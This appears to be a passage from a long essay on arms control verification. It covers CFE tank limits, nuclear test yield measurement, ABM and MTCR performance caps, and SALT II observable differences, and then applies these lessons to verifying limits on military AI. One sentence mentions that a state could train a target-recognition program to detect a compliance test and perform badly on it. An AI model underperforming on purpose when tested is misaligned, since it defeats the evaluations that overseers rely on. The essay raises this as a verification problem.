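Instead of destroying some vehicles, a state could convert them into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines. It could convert up to 5.7% of its tank allowance, to a maximum of 750 tanks, or 150 tanks if that was more. Inspectors could watch the destruction at any time. The host could not refuse them, and these visits did not count towards their quotas. Inspectors could write down serial numbers beforehand and check them afterwards, so a state could not claim the same tank twice.

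### Weapons beyond the Urals

The limits applied only west of the Urals, and states had to destroy surplus weapons only if they were inside that area when the treaty was signed or took effect. The Soviet Union took advantage of both rules. It acknowledged in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) that it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals between January 1989 and the signing. About half of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and the rest into storage. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* (1990) that such transfers had roughly halved the number of weapons due for destruction, to about 50,000.

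The transfers were legal, since there was no treaty yet. But Soviet diplomats had given very different figures in 1988, and Harahan and Kuhn report that American officials told Bush of a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 items. The Soviets replied that their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had described the transfers in a letter to Washington five weeks before the signing.

The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. The Soviet negotiator had told colleagues to expect about 1,600 objects of verification, but the declaration listed fewer than 1,000. Under the 20% rule, the Soviet Union therefore had to accept fewer than 200 inspections in the first 120 days, instead of about 320.

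In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the rest in sets that could quickly equip whole formations. Foreign inspectors had no right to check, but the Soviet Union would leave "sufficient visible evidence" for satellites and aircraft.

Russia inherited the pledge and was slow to carry it out. As the deadline approached, a Russian general said his country had destroyed only 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces, less than a third of the total, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. He blamed the cost and argued that years in the open without maintenance had made the weapons useless. The other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, which Russia missed for tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports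 that Russia fulfilled the pledge a dozen years after it was made.

### Divisions transferred to the navy

The second dispute concerned weapons that had stayed west of the Urals. According to Harahan and Kuhn, the Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force under the navy. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. They also classed 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment. After some corrections, the Soviet declaration still left out almost 5,500 weapons.

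The other 21 signatories rejected this reading. Article III covered all tanks in the area, and none of its exceptions mentioned navies. The United States and others suspended ratification. In May 1991 President Mikhail Gorbachev sent his chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders to settle the matter. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* recounts that the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, had told Moiseyev he would agree to disarm those units "only over his dead body".

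The compromise of June 1991 let each side keep its own interpretation of Article III. The Soviet Union accepted a legally binding cap on the disputed forces and agreed to open the naval units to challenge inspections. It also agreed to extra cuts equal to what those units held: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Converting MT-LBs into look-alikes accounted for 753 of the armoured vehicle cuts.

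Half of the tanks, or 466.5, had to be destroyed inside the treaty area. According to the American commentary, Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

The dispute had taken about seven months to settle, even though the weapons were large, the definitions were clear and the numbers were on paper. Reversing the effect of reassigning a unit required a second agreement, though the reassignment itself had taken only an order. To prevent reassignments from exempting weapons, the negotiators added a general rule that all land-based weapons of the types limited by the treaty would count if they were in the area, whichever service owned them, unless the texts made a specific exception.

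### Results and collapse

Weeks after the compromise, the Soviet Union began to break up, and in 1992 the successor states divided its allowances among themselves. The signatories applied the treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992, and it formally entered into force on 9 November. The division created problems of ownership. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the Black Sea Fleet's ground forces in Crimea had 271 tanks and 749 armoured vehicles that Russia controlled but that counted against Ukraine's limits, and that Ukraine could neither destroy them nor make Russia remove them.

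The reductions went largely to plan. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that states had destroyed 50,000 pieces of equipment by 1995. In ratification papers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had expected the Warsaw Pact to destroy over 34,600 weapons and NATO about 3,700, not counting those Germany had inherited from East Germany. States carried out more than 4,000 on-site inspections under the treaty.

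The flank limits caused the most trouble. They had seemed tolerable to Moscow in 1990, but after the Soviet collapse they restricted where Russia could put forces on its own territory. Russia could have only 700 active tanks in its two flank districts, Leningrad and the North Caucasus. In 1993 its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a revision, and Harahan and Kuhn report that the general staff wanted room for another mechanised division. The war in Chechnya gave Russia a further reason to exceed the limits. The parties settled the dispute in 1996, mainly by shrinking the flank zone.

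The treaty set limits for each of two alliances, which made little sense once former Warsaw Pact members were preparing to join NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version in Istanbul that set limits for each country instead. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force.

Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and stopped sending data and accepting inspections. The treaty provides for withdrawal at 150 days' notice but has no clause on suspension. NATO members stopped sharing their data with Russia in 2011. In June 2023, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal, and it left on 7 November. The United States and its allies suspended their obligations in response, and Belarus suspended its own in 2024.

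Russia stopped participating in the treaty in 2007 because it objected to NATO's enlargement and to the limits on its own deployments. Tanks could still be counted, but inspectors could not resolve either objection. A cap on military AI could fail in the same way, even with perfect measurement.

### Why tanks were countable

Four features of the weapons made this system workable. The first was that they were large, so inspectors could ignore small rooms and containers, and satellites could watch the rest.

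Few countries made tanks, and they made few models. In 1990 the two alliances declared more than 58,000 tanks, all of which belonged to the 21 types on the treaty's list. An inspector could learn to recognise every type from photographs.

Production was also slow. Even at the height of the Cold War, Soviet factories built no more than a few thousand tanks a year, so each annual declaration stayed roughly accurate until the next. A state could not double its tank force in the 150 days between giving notice of withdrawal and leaving the treaty.

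Finally, armies kept their tanks at fixed bases with workshops, fuel and railway connections, so the treaty's inspectors could visit fewer than 1,000 known places instead of searching for some 20,000 Soviet tanks.

Armed drones share some of these features, depending on their size, but software has none of them. The research exemption did little to weaken the treaty in 1990, because a few experimental tanks could not decide a war. The same exemption would weaken a limit on software more, because a targeting program that has passed its tests is already a finished weapon, and its owner can copy it to thousands of vehicles within hours.

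The treaty also counted weapons without regard to quality. A T-34 from the 1940s and a new M-1 each counted as one tank. Because every version of a type counted the same, an army could improve the sights, computers and ammunition of its whole fleet, or add AI that finds targets, without using more of its allowance.

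## Have treaties limited what a weapon can do, and not only how many exist?

States have capped what weapons can do, with limits on nuclear test explosions, missile defences and exported missiles. Each time, they had to agree on what to measure and what would count as evidence of a breach. A limit on numbers, like the CFE treaty's, would do little to restrict software, which an army can easily copy, but a performance cap would apply to every copy.

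### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of roughly 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not cap the number of tests, requiring only that each side keep it "to a minimum".

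The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came out of bargaining in Washington. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it would barely affect the American weapons programme.

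Both sides could test above the limit until it took effect on 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototypes at roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had yielded enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. In the 14 years after the limit took effect, the United States set off about 220 nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

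The treaty did not limit the warheads that either side deployed. In 1987 a Defense Department witness put most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads in the 500-kiloton range. Better methods of extrapolating from smaller tests also made large tests less important.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion compresses the surrounding rock, and the compression travels through the Earth as a P wave, much as sound travels through air. Stations thousands of kilometres away record it. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, divide it by the length of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance to get the magnitude, written m_b.

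To turn a magnitude into a yield, they need past explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × m_b − 4.95

Seismic readings from Nevada tests were a poor guide to the size of Soviet explosions. The deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. The same bomb therefore produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. American seismologists had seen this effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island measured 300 kilotons on the Nevada scale.

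The remedy was to subtract a correction from each Soviet magnitude. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in the correction had a large effect on the estimated yield. The table applies the Nevada formula to a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached after 1976.

| Correction subtracted | Origin of the correction | Resulting yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nevada formula as it stands | About 630 kilotons |
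| 0.2 | US government, 1977 | About 350 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan | About 170 kilotons |

The US government's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously in 1977 that a correction was necessary. But they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure they never underestimated a Soviet test, and this made false alarms likely. From 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

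Some critics thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had adopted it instead of challenging Moscow, and had thereby made tests of around 300 kilotons count as compliant.

The geological evidence counts against the accusation that Soviet tests broke the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, lists independent signs of hot rock under Nevada, including high heat flow and slow seismic waves. It also reports that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did so when seismologists analyzed them the same way. Evernden and Marsh's figure of 170 kilotons is still over the limit,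 but they thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. A calculation that added surface waves to the P-wave data gave an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986.

### How much cheating does an error allow?

The wrong correction was a systematic error, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. Measurements also contain random error, which scatters them on both sides of the true value. In the 1980s, American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. On that basis, 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

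Random errors in measuring a test's yield would not reliably help a country cheat. The Defense Department told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, but the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below. Three such explosions had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. The country also could not choose the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton explosion might register as 450. A systematic error would reliably help only if it lowered the readings and the country knew about it, but the American error in Kazakhstan raised them.

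Random measurement error is more of a problem for an honest state. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, a rival with factor-of-two accuracy would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. Designers also cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so a test planned within the limit may actually exceed it. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a reading of 160 kilotons to a driver clocked at 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and thought a violation was likely only when readings reached about 180 to 190 kilotons. Since small breaches will go unpunished, it advised against setting a limit just below a yield of special military value.

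Observers can reduce random error in yield estimates by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combination is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three factor-of-two methods together give a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce a systematic error that they share. Correcting that error requires calibrating the methods on explosions whose yield both sides know.

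### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with CORRTEX, a technique in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3, and seismologists expected to do as well once they had calibrated the Soviet site. But near the limit, an error of one metre in the cable's position would change the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

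The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* describes the December 1987 compromise, which let each country use either method to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site.

During the resulting Joint Verification Experiment, several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch an American test. CORRTEX reportedly measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS called it a violation. According to TASS, Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. Washington had been less lenient about readings from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, but the State Department declared that this test conformed to the treaty. It was probably right, because a reading of 163 is well within the error of a method accurate to a factor of 1.3.

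The experiment gave each side measurements from the other's test site and showed that both would admit foreign instruments. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some had occurred. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible.

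A new protocol let each side measure yield on site for any test planned above 50 kilotons and inspect any planned above 35. If a test had an unusual layout, the other side could demand a reference test with a standard layout to compare the readings. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under these rules.

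Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban used the dispute to gain time, and that measurement was never the main issue. One piece of evidence for this is that the US government considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough for verification in 1974, but later demanded a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX.

### Missile defences and the ban on testing "in an ABM mode"

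The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles, at first allowing each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. Both countries could still build defences against shorter-range missiles, but they could not give these defences the ability to stop long-range missiles or test them "in an ABM mode", which roughly meant against targets that flew like long-range missiles. An interceptor's ability is hard to judge from outside, but radars and satellites can observe its flight tests.

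In the 1990s the United States was developing better defences against shorter-range missiles. Russia feared that it might turn them against Russian long-range missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains. In September 1997 the two countries, with three other former Soviet republics, signed statements that drew the line in numbers:

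- **Interceptors up to 3 kilometres per second:** the treaty would not limit these systems if their owners never tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.
- **Faster interceptors:** the same limits on targets applied, and no interceptors could be based in space. Each country would decide for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty.

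The two limits on targets are consistent with each other. By simple ballistics, a missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to travel 10,000, so the speeds differed enough for a limit to separate shorter-range missiles from longer-range ones.

The limit on interceptor speed was weaker. The State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement on ABM Treaty* (1997) defines the slower class by "maximum demonstrated velocities". An interceptor capable of 4 kilometres per second would therefore belong to that class until somebody flew it faster than 3 kilometres per second. A permitted system might also be able to hit a long-range missile even though nobody had tested it against one.

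Faster interceptors worried Russia more, but the negotiators left the main question about them open. The two presidents offered some reassurance in a joint statement of March 1997, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). They said neither side had plans for interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea, though either side could change its plans.

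The agreements met opposition in Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* argued that the ABM Treaty had expired with the Soviet Union and that the new texts would revive it. The agreements never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. The episode shows that rivals can agree on a numerical line between permitted and forbidden weapons, but not whether they would have kept to it.

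### A range and payload line for exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987 and now with 35 member states, is a set of export guidelines, not a treaty. It doesn't restrict what its members build for themselves. Its strictest rule is a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of unmanned systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should refuse these exports in almost every case.

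Manufacturers have designed missiles to fall just within the limits. Russia has offered foreign buyers the Iskander-E, a ballistic missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a 480-kilogram warhead, while its own army has a version that flies considerably farther.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covered large drones and missiles but not piloted aircraft, so an American company could find it easier to export an F-16 fighter than a Reaper drone. In 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the change applied to drones such as the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. The White House complained that the standards were more than three decades old and favoured countries outside the regime.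 It invoked its "national discretion" after seeking its partners' agreement for over two years.

The Biden administration kept the exception. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Reuters (2025) reported that this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

The limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms stayed the same throughout and were easy to measure, but the United States weakened the rule by changing which machines it applied them to. A cap on performance therefore needs a rule for which machines count, as much as a cap on inventory does. It also needs a way to update the figures without one reluctant member blocking the change. Otherwise, the state with the most to sell may update them on its own.

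### Which conditions could an AI test meet?

Nobody appears to have proposed a treaty that caps a military AI system's test score, so anyone designing one has to extrapolate from these cases. For example, two states could agree that no target recogniser may find more than 80% of the vehicles in a standard set of aerial photographs at a fixed rate of false alarms.

The two countries could probably agree on the test, but they would have to calibrate it. A program trained on deserts may do badly in forests, and its score would then be a poor measure of its real ability, just as a formula based on nuclear tests in Nevada was a poor measure of the size of tests in Kazakhstan. Running one shared reference program on both countries' photographs would serve the same purpose as a calibration explosion.

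Random error would be a minor problem. With 1,000 vehicles in the test, a program with a true detection rate of 80% would score between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95 runs out of 100. Seismologists never came near that precision, and the testers could improve it by adding photographs. A margin of three or four percentage points would protect honest states from most false accusations.

Systematic error is much more dangerous here than it was for nuclear tests. The owner could submit a weakened copy of the program, or train the program to recognise the test and perform badly on it. Both tricks lower the score in a way the owner knows about, and only that kind of measurement error reliably helps a cheat.

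An army could also easily get around a cap on AI by combining systems that each stay within it. For example, it could run three legal recognisers on the same photograph. If each found 80% of the vehicles and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would find 99.2%, though with more false alarms. Real programs tend to miss the same vehicles, so the gain would be smaller. The protocol to the test ban addressed a similar loophole by adding together the yields of all explosions within a two-kilometre circle and a tenth of a second. A cap on AI would likewise have to count systems that an army runs together as one system.

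An AI test clearly fails the condition that other countries can observe it. Seismographs in other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion, and radar can track a missile, but a program sorting photographs gives off no signal that a foreign government could detect. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests constrained weapon designers somewhat because they wanted full-scale tests and could not hide them. AI developers could run forbidden tests in an ordinary office and show inspectors only the permitted ones.

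Limits on the machine that carries the software would be easier to check. A drone has to fly to demonstrate its range, speed and payload, and other states can watch at least some of those flights. Such limits would restrict how far an AI weapon could reach, but not how well it chose its targets.

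## Can an inspector tell a limited AI system from a permitted one?

Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and processor and differ only in whether the software lets them choose their own targets. If a cap covers only one of them, inspectors need a way to tell them apart. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with bombers in the 1970s, and they dealt with it by requiring visible differences between the aircraft that were limited and those that were not.

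### Bombers with and without cruise missiles

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), allowed each side a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, a combined limit of 1,320 applied to launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads and bombers equipped for cruise missiles (pilotless winged weapons) with a range above 600 kilometres.

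In November 1978 the United States had 1,046 launchers of that kind and 574 heavy bombers, none of which yet carried long-range cruise missiles. It could equip 274 bombers with them before reaching the limit of 1,320. If Soviet satellites had been unable to tell those bombers from the others, all 574 might have counted, for a total of 1,620, so the United States had its own reason to make the difference visible.

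The negotiators solved this with the functionally related observable difference (FROD), a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can perform a mission the treaty limits. The other side had to be able to see it by national technical means, such as satellites. A missing bomb bay would qualify because the aircraft could not drop bombs without one, but a painted stripe would not, because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do.

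The rule for cruise missiles was easier for existing bomber types. A B-52 without cruise missiles only had to look different from one with them, whether or not the difference affected its function. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing at the wing root of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could see the difference.

Several Soviet aircraft were hard to classify. The Tu-142 submarine hunter was a version of the Tu-95 heavy bomber, so the negotiators exempted it by name. The Soviet Union also had 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, and it promised to give them FRODs within six months of the treaty taking effect. The worst dispute concerned the Tu-22M "Backfire", a medium bomber that might have reached the United States if refuelled in flight. No visible feature could show whether it had that reach. The treaty left the Backfire out, and Brezhnev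 assured Carter in writing that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range or build it any faster.

The missiles were even harder to judge than the bombers. Robert O'Neill, in his foreword to Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles and SALT II, observes that nobody could reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead from its exterior, its test flights or the aircraft that carried it. The negotiators therefore counted missiles by type. If one missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Likewise, once a state had tested or deployed one drone as a weapon, all drones of that type counted as weapons.

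Neither country ratified SALT II. Carter and later Ronald Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that both sides honoured the treaty's terms until 1986. That November the United States openly exceeded the 1,320 limit by equipping its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles.

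### The converted B-1B

Later treaties dealt with differences that satellites could not detect. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, a state could remove a bomber from the count by making it unable to use nuclear weapons. To convert the B-1B, American workers welded a metal sleeve into the mounting points for external cruise-missile pylons and removed the nuclear-only cable connectors from the weapons bays. The Air Force finished the conversions in 2011, and Russian inspectors could examine the results.

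The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes, which led to a long dispute. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that they were incapable of nuclear use, and the United States replied that it had followed the treaty. The two governments disagreed even though they had physical changes to inspect and decades of inspection experience. If an AI system is limited by its software, inspectors may have no physical change, such as a missing connector, to look for.

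### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientists who proposed an "AI cartel", use two properties of a technology to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on its appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

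Inspectors need a closer look when distinguishability is low, but looking closer exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, and the table shows how it applies to some of them and to AI.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
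| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | High | Low | Satellites were enough to check the SALT limits |
| Tanks | High | High in armies, low in the economy | The CFE treaty allowed inspections but restricted their time and place |
| Production of nuclear material | Low | Low | States accepted intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Low | High | A ban on biological weapons exists, but without an inspectorate |
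| AI | Low | High | Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on AI itself to fail |

The theory also places drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone, so it is discouraging for the two military fields where narrow AI seems most useful.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, however. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets still stood on open pads. This also made the missiles easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe infer that governments could deliberately make military AI recognisable.

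Some AI hardware is already fairly visible. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of inspection. He notes that a cluster is a big industrial installation that draws a lot of power, though the same one may serve researchers, companies and intelligence agencies. A finished target recogniser is much closer to biotechnology, since it can fit on a memory card.

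The theory is less helpful for domain caps than it first appears, because it concerns the line between military and civilian technology, while a domain cap often has to separate one weapon from another. An inspector who finds missiles under a drone's wings knows that it is a weapon, but not whether a person or a program will choose the target. FRODs were designed to distinguish one weapon from another.

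### Who would join an "AI cartel"?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. They doubt one dominant state could do this, since American chip controls did not stop Chinese firms such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, because too many other countries and companies matter.

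The members might put a cryptographic watermark in all military AI to identify it. They might require special chips, or development on networks with no connection to civilian ones. They could also require that people be able to trace how a military system reached its decisions. Auditors would check these features, and countries outside the group would have to adopt them to buy advanced military AI from its members. Vaynman and Volpe offer these features as preliminary examples and leave the detailed rules to later research.

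They argue that companies would join for commercial reasons, and they give a precedent for each:

- **Higher prices:** wood with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate sells for more.
- **Fear of exclusion:** American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if their country stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **Government help:** the Kimberley Process against conflict diamonds relies on customs services that companies could not provide themselves.

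The chemical case is the most persuasive, because a company shut out of American and allied defence contracts would lose a great deal. The comparison with wood is weaker. Shoppers may pay extra for certified wood, but the buyer of a secret, unmarked weapon would be the government responsible for enforcing the marking.

Vaynman and Volpe think recognisable weapons appeal to states because they deter rivals in peacetime and keep open the option of limiting the weapons later. This is plausible for weapons that a state wants its rival to notice, but much less so for weapons that depend on surprise. If an army marked the drones that could find targets without a radio link, for example, an enemy who learned to recognise them would know which drones it could not stop by jamming.

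Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that members of the cartel would have incentives to cheat. They say it is viable only if a secret lead would be short and bring a limited advantage. But those conditions are least likely to hold for the systems that rivals fear most, which are the ones a cap would need to cover.

Under SALT II, a bomber of a type equipped for cruise missiles counted as a carrier of them unless a visible difference showed otherwise, so its owner gained by providing the difference. A treaty on AI could likewise count every armed drone as autonomous until its owner demonstrated that it was not. This might give owners a better incentive than Vaynman and Volpe's watermark, which goes on the systems a treaty limits, so a cheat can leave it off. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule for military AI.

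### Parts an inspector could look for

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be simple to check. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that inspectors could easily recognise most such vehicles because they have no room for a crew. The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann (2024) judged in *Verification Is Possible* that they would not give them up any time soon. A realistic treaty would therefore have to permit remote control and limit autonomy.

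Conversion between the two could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software, as Gubrud and Altmann put it. Most of the visible parts of a drone therefore reveal little about who controls it:

| Feature | What it could show | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb bay, weapon mounts or gun | The drone can carry weapons | Remotely controlled and autonomous drones both have them |
| Radio link | A person could control the drone | An autonomous drone can carry a radio it does not need |
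| Cameras and other sensors | What the drone can perceive | A remote pilot needs them too |
| Onboard processor | How demanding a program the drone can run | Navigation and video also need processors |
| Hash of the software | The program matches one that inspectors recorded | The owner can load another program later |

A missing part is better evidence of a drone's limits than a part that is present. If a drone has no processor able to run a target recogniser, a software update cannot make it recognise targets on its own. The missing processor is a functionally related observable difference (FROD) because it limits what the drone can do. But efficient recognisers run on modest chips, so a processor weak enough to reassure a rival might also be too weak for safe navigation. And a drone with no onboard recogniser could still send its video to an AI system on the ground, which would choose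 the target and send back the order to fire.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests looking for AI chips and then tracing which parts of a weapon they control. Rules could then allow AI for some tasks and exclude it from others. The paper divides the weapon into "quarantine zones", which inspectors do not enter and where they assume AI is present, and "verification zones", where they can examine code and hardware.

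On a drone, the operating system and navigation software might be in quarantine while the firing mechanism was in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace the commands that reach the firing mechanism back to their source. If any could come from a quarantined part, inspectors would have to assume that AI could fire the weapon. If commands could come only from the radio receiver, the drone's own AI could not fire it. The owner would reveal much less than in a full software inspection, but it would still have to let a rival inspect its weapon.

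This arrangement would show that the order came from outside the drone, but not that a person gave it. The program at the other end of the radio link would need the same scrutiny.

### Keeping the software fixed

Even a perfect inspection would not prevent a software update after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt proposes to detect such changes with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code (64 characters in a common version). Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

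Inspectors would first examine the program and record its hash. On later visits they would recalculate the hash, and if it matched the recorded one, they would not need to read the program again.

The method has three weaknesses. A matching hash shows only that a program is unchanged, so inspectors must rely on the first examination, and even specialists cannot fully interpret a large neural network. The check also depends on the computer that performs it, since a drone could store two programs and present the approved one to inspectors. Finally, every legitimate software fix changes the hash, so inspectors would have to approve each new version.

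Digital signatures could enforce the rule between visits. Phones and games consoles already block software that lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer. A drone's processor could likewise block any program that the treaty inspectorate had not signed. But if a rival state had a say in the inspectorate, it could delay signing an urgent software fix, and few armies would accept that in wartime. The owner could also replace the processor with one that did not check signatures.

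Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the electromagnetic radiation a running computer gives off, since an unexpected pattern might reveal altered code. He presents all these methods as starting points for engineers and assumes that a determined state could find ways to deceive inspectors who use them.

Hardware offers a firmer barrier. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory, which holds a program that users cannot overwrite, and application-specific chips, which manufacturers design for one kind of task. A neural network's weights would have to be fixed as well as the chip and program that run them, because the same network can recognise pedestrians with one set of weights and tanks with another.

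Three parts of a remotely controlled drone would therefore need to be permanent: the route by which a firing order reaches the weapon, the image-processing program, and that program's weights. The drone could have no spare processor able to run other software, and it would need seals that show whether anyone had changed a circuit board. Even with these measures, inspectors would need to check it repeatedly, because mechanics can replace a board much faster than a wing.

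This would force an army to replace parts across its whole fleet whenever it needed to correct a fault or retrain a recogniser because the enemy had changed its camouflage. That might be tolerable for the system that authorises firing, which rarely needs to change, but much less so for the one that interprets images.

### Checking human control after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid inspecting the weapon's software at all. They would let armies keep remotely controlled weapons and require proof, after each attack, that a person had ordered it. This is a use limit, and the proof would work as follows:

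1. The control station records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device with published hardware and software, which they call a "glass box", stores a hash of this record and the time of the order to fire.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
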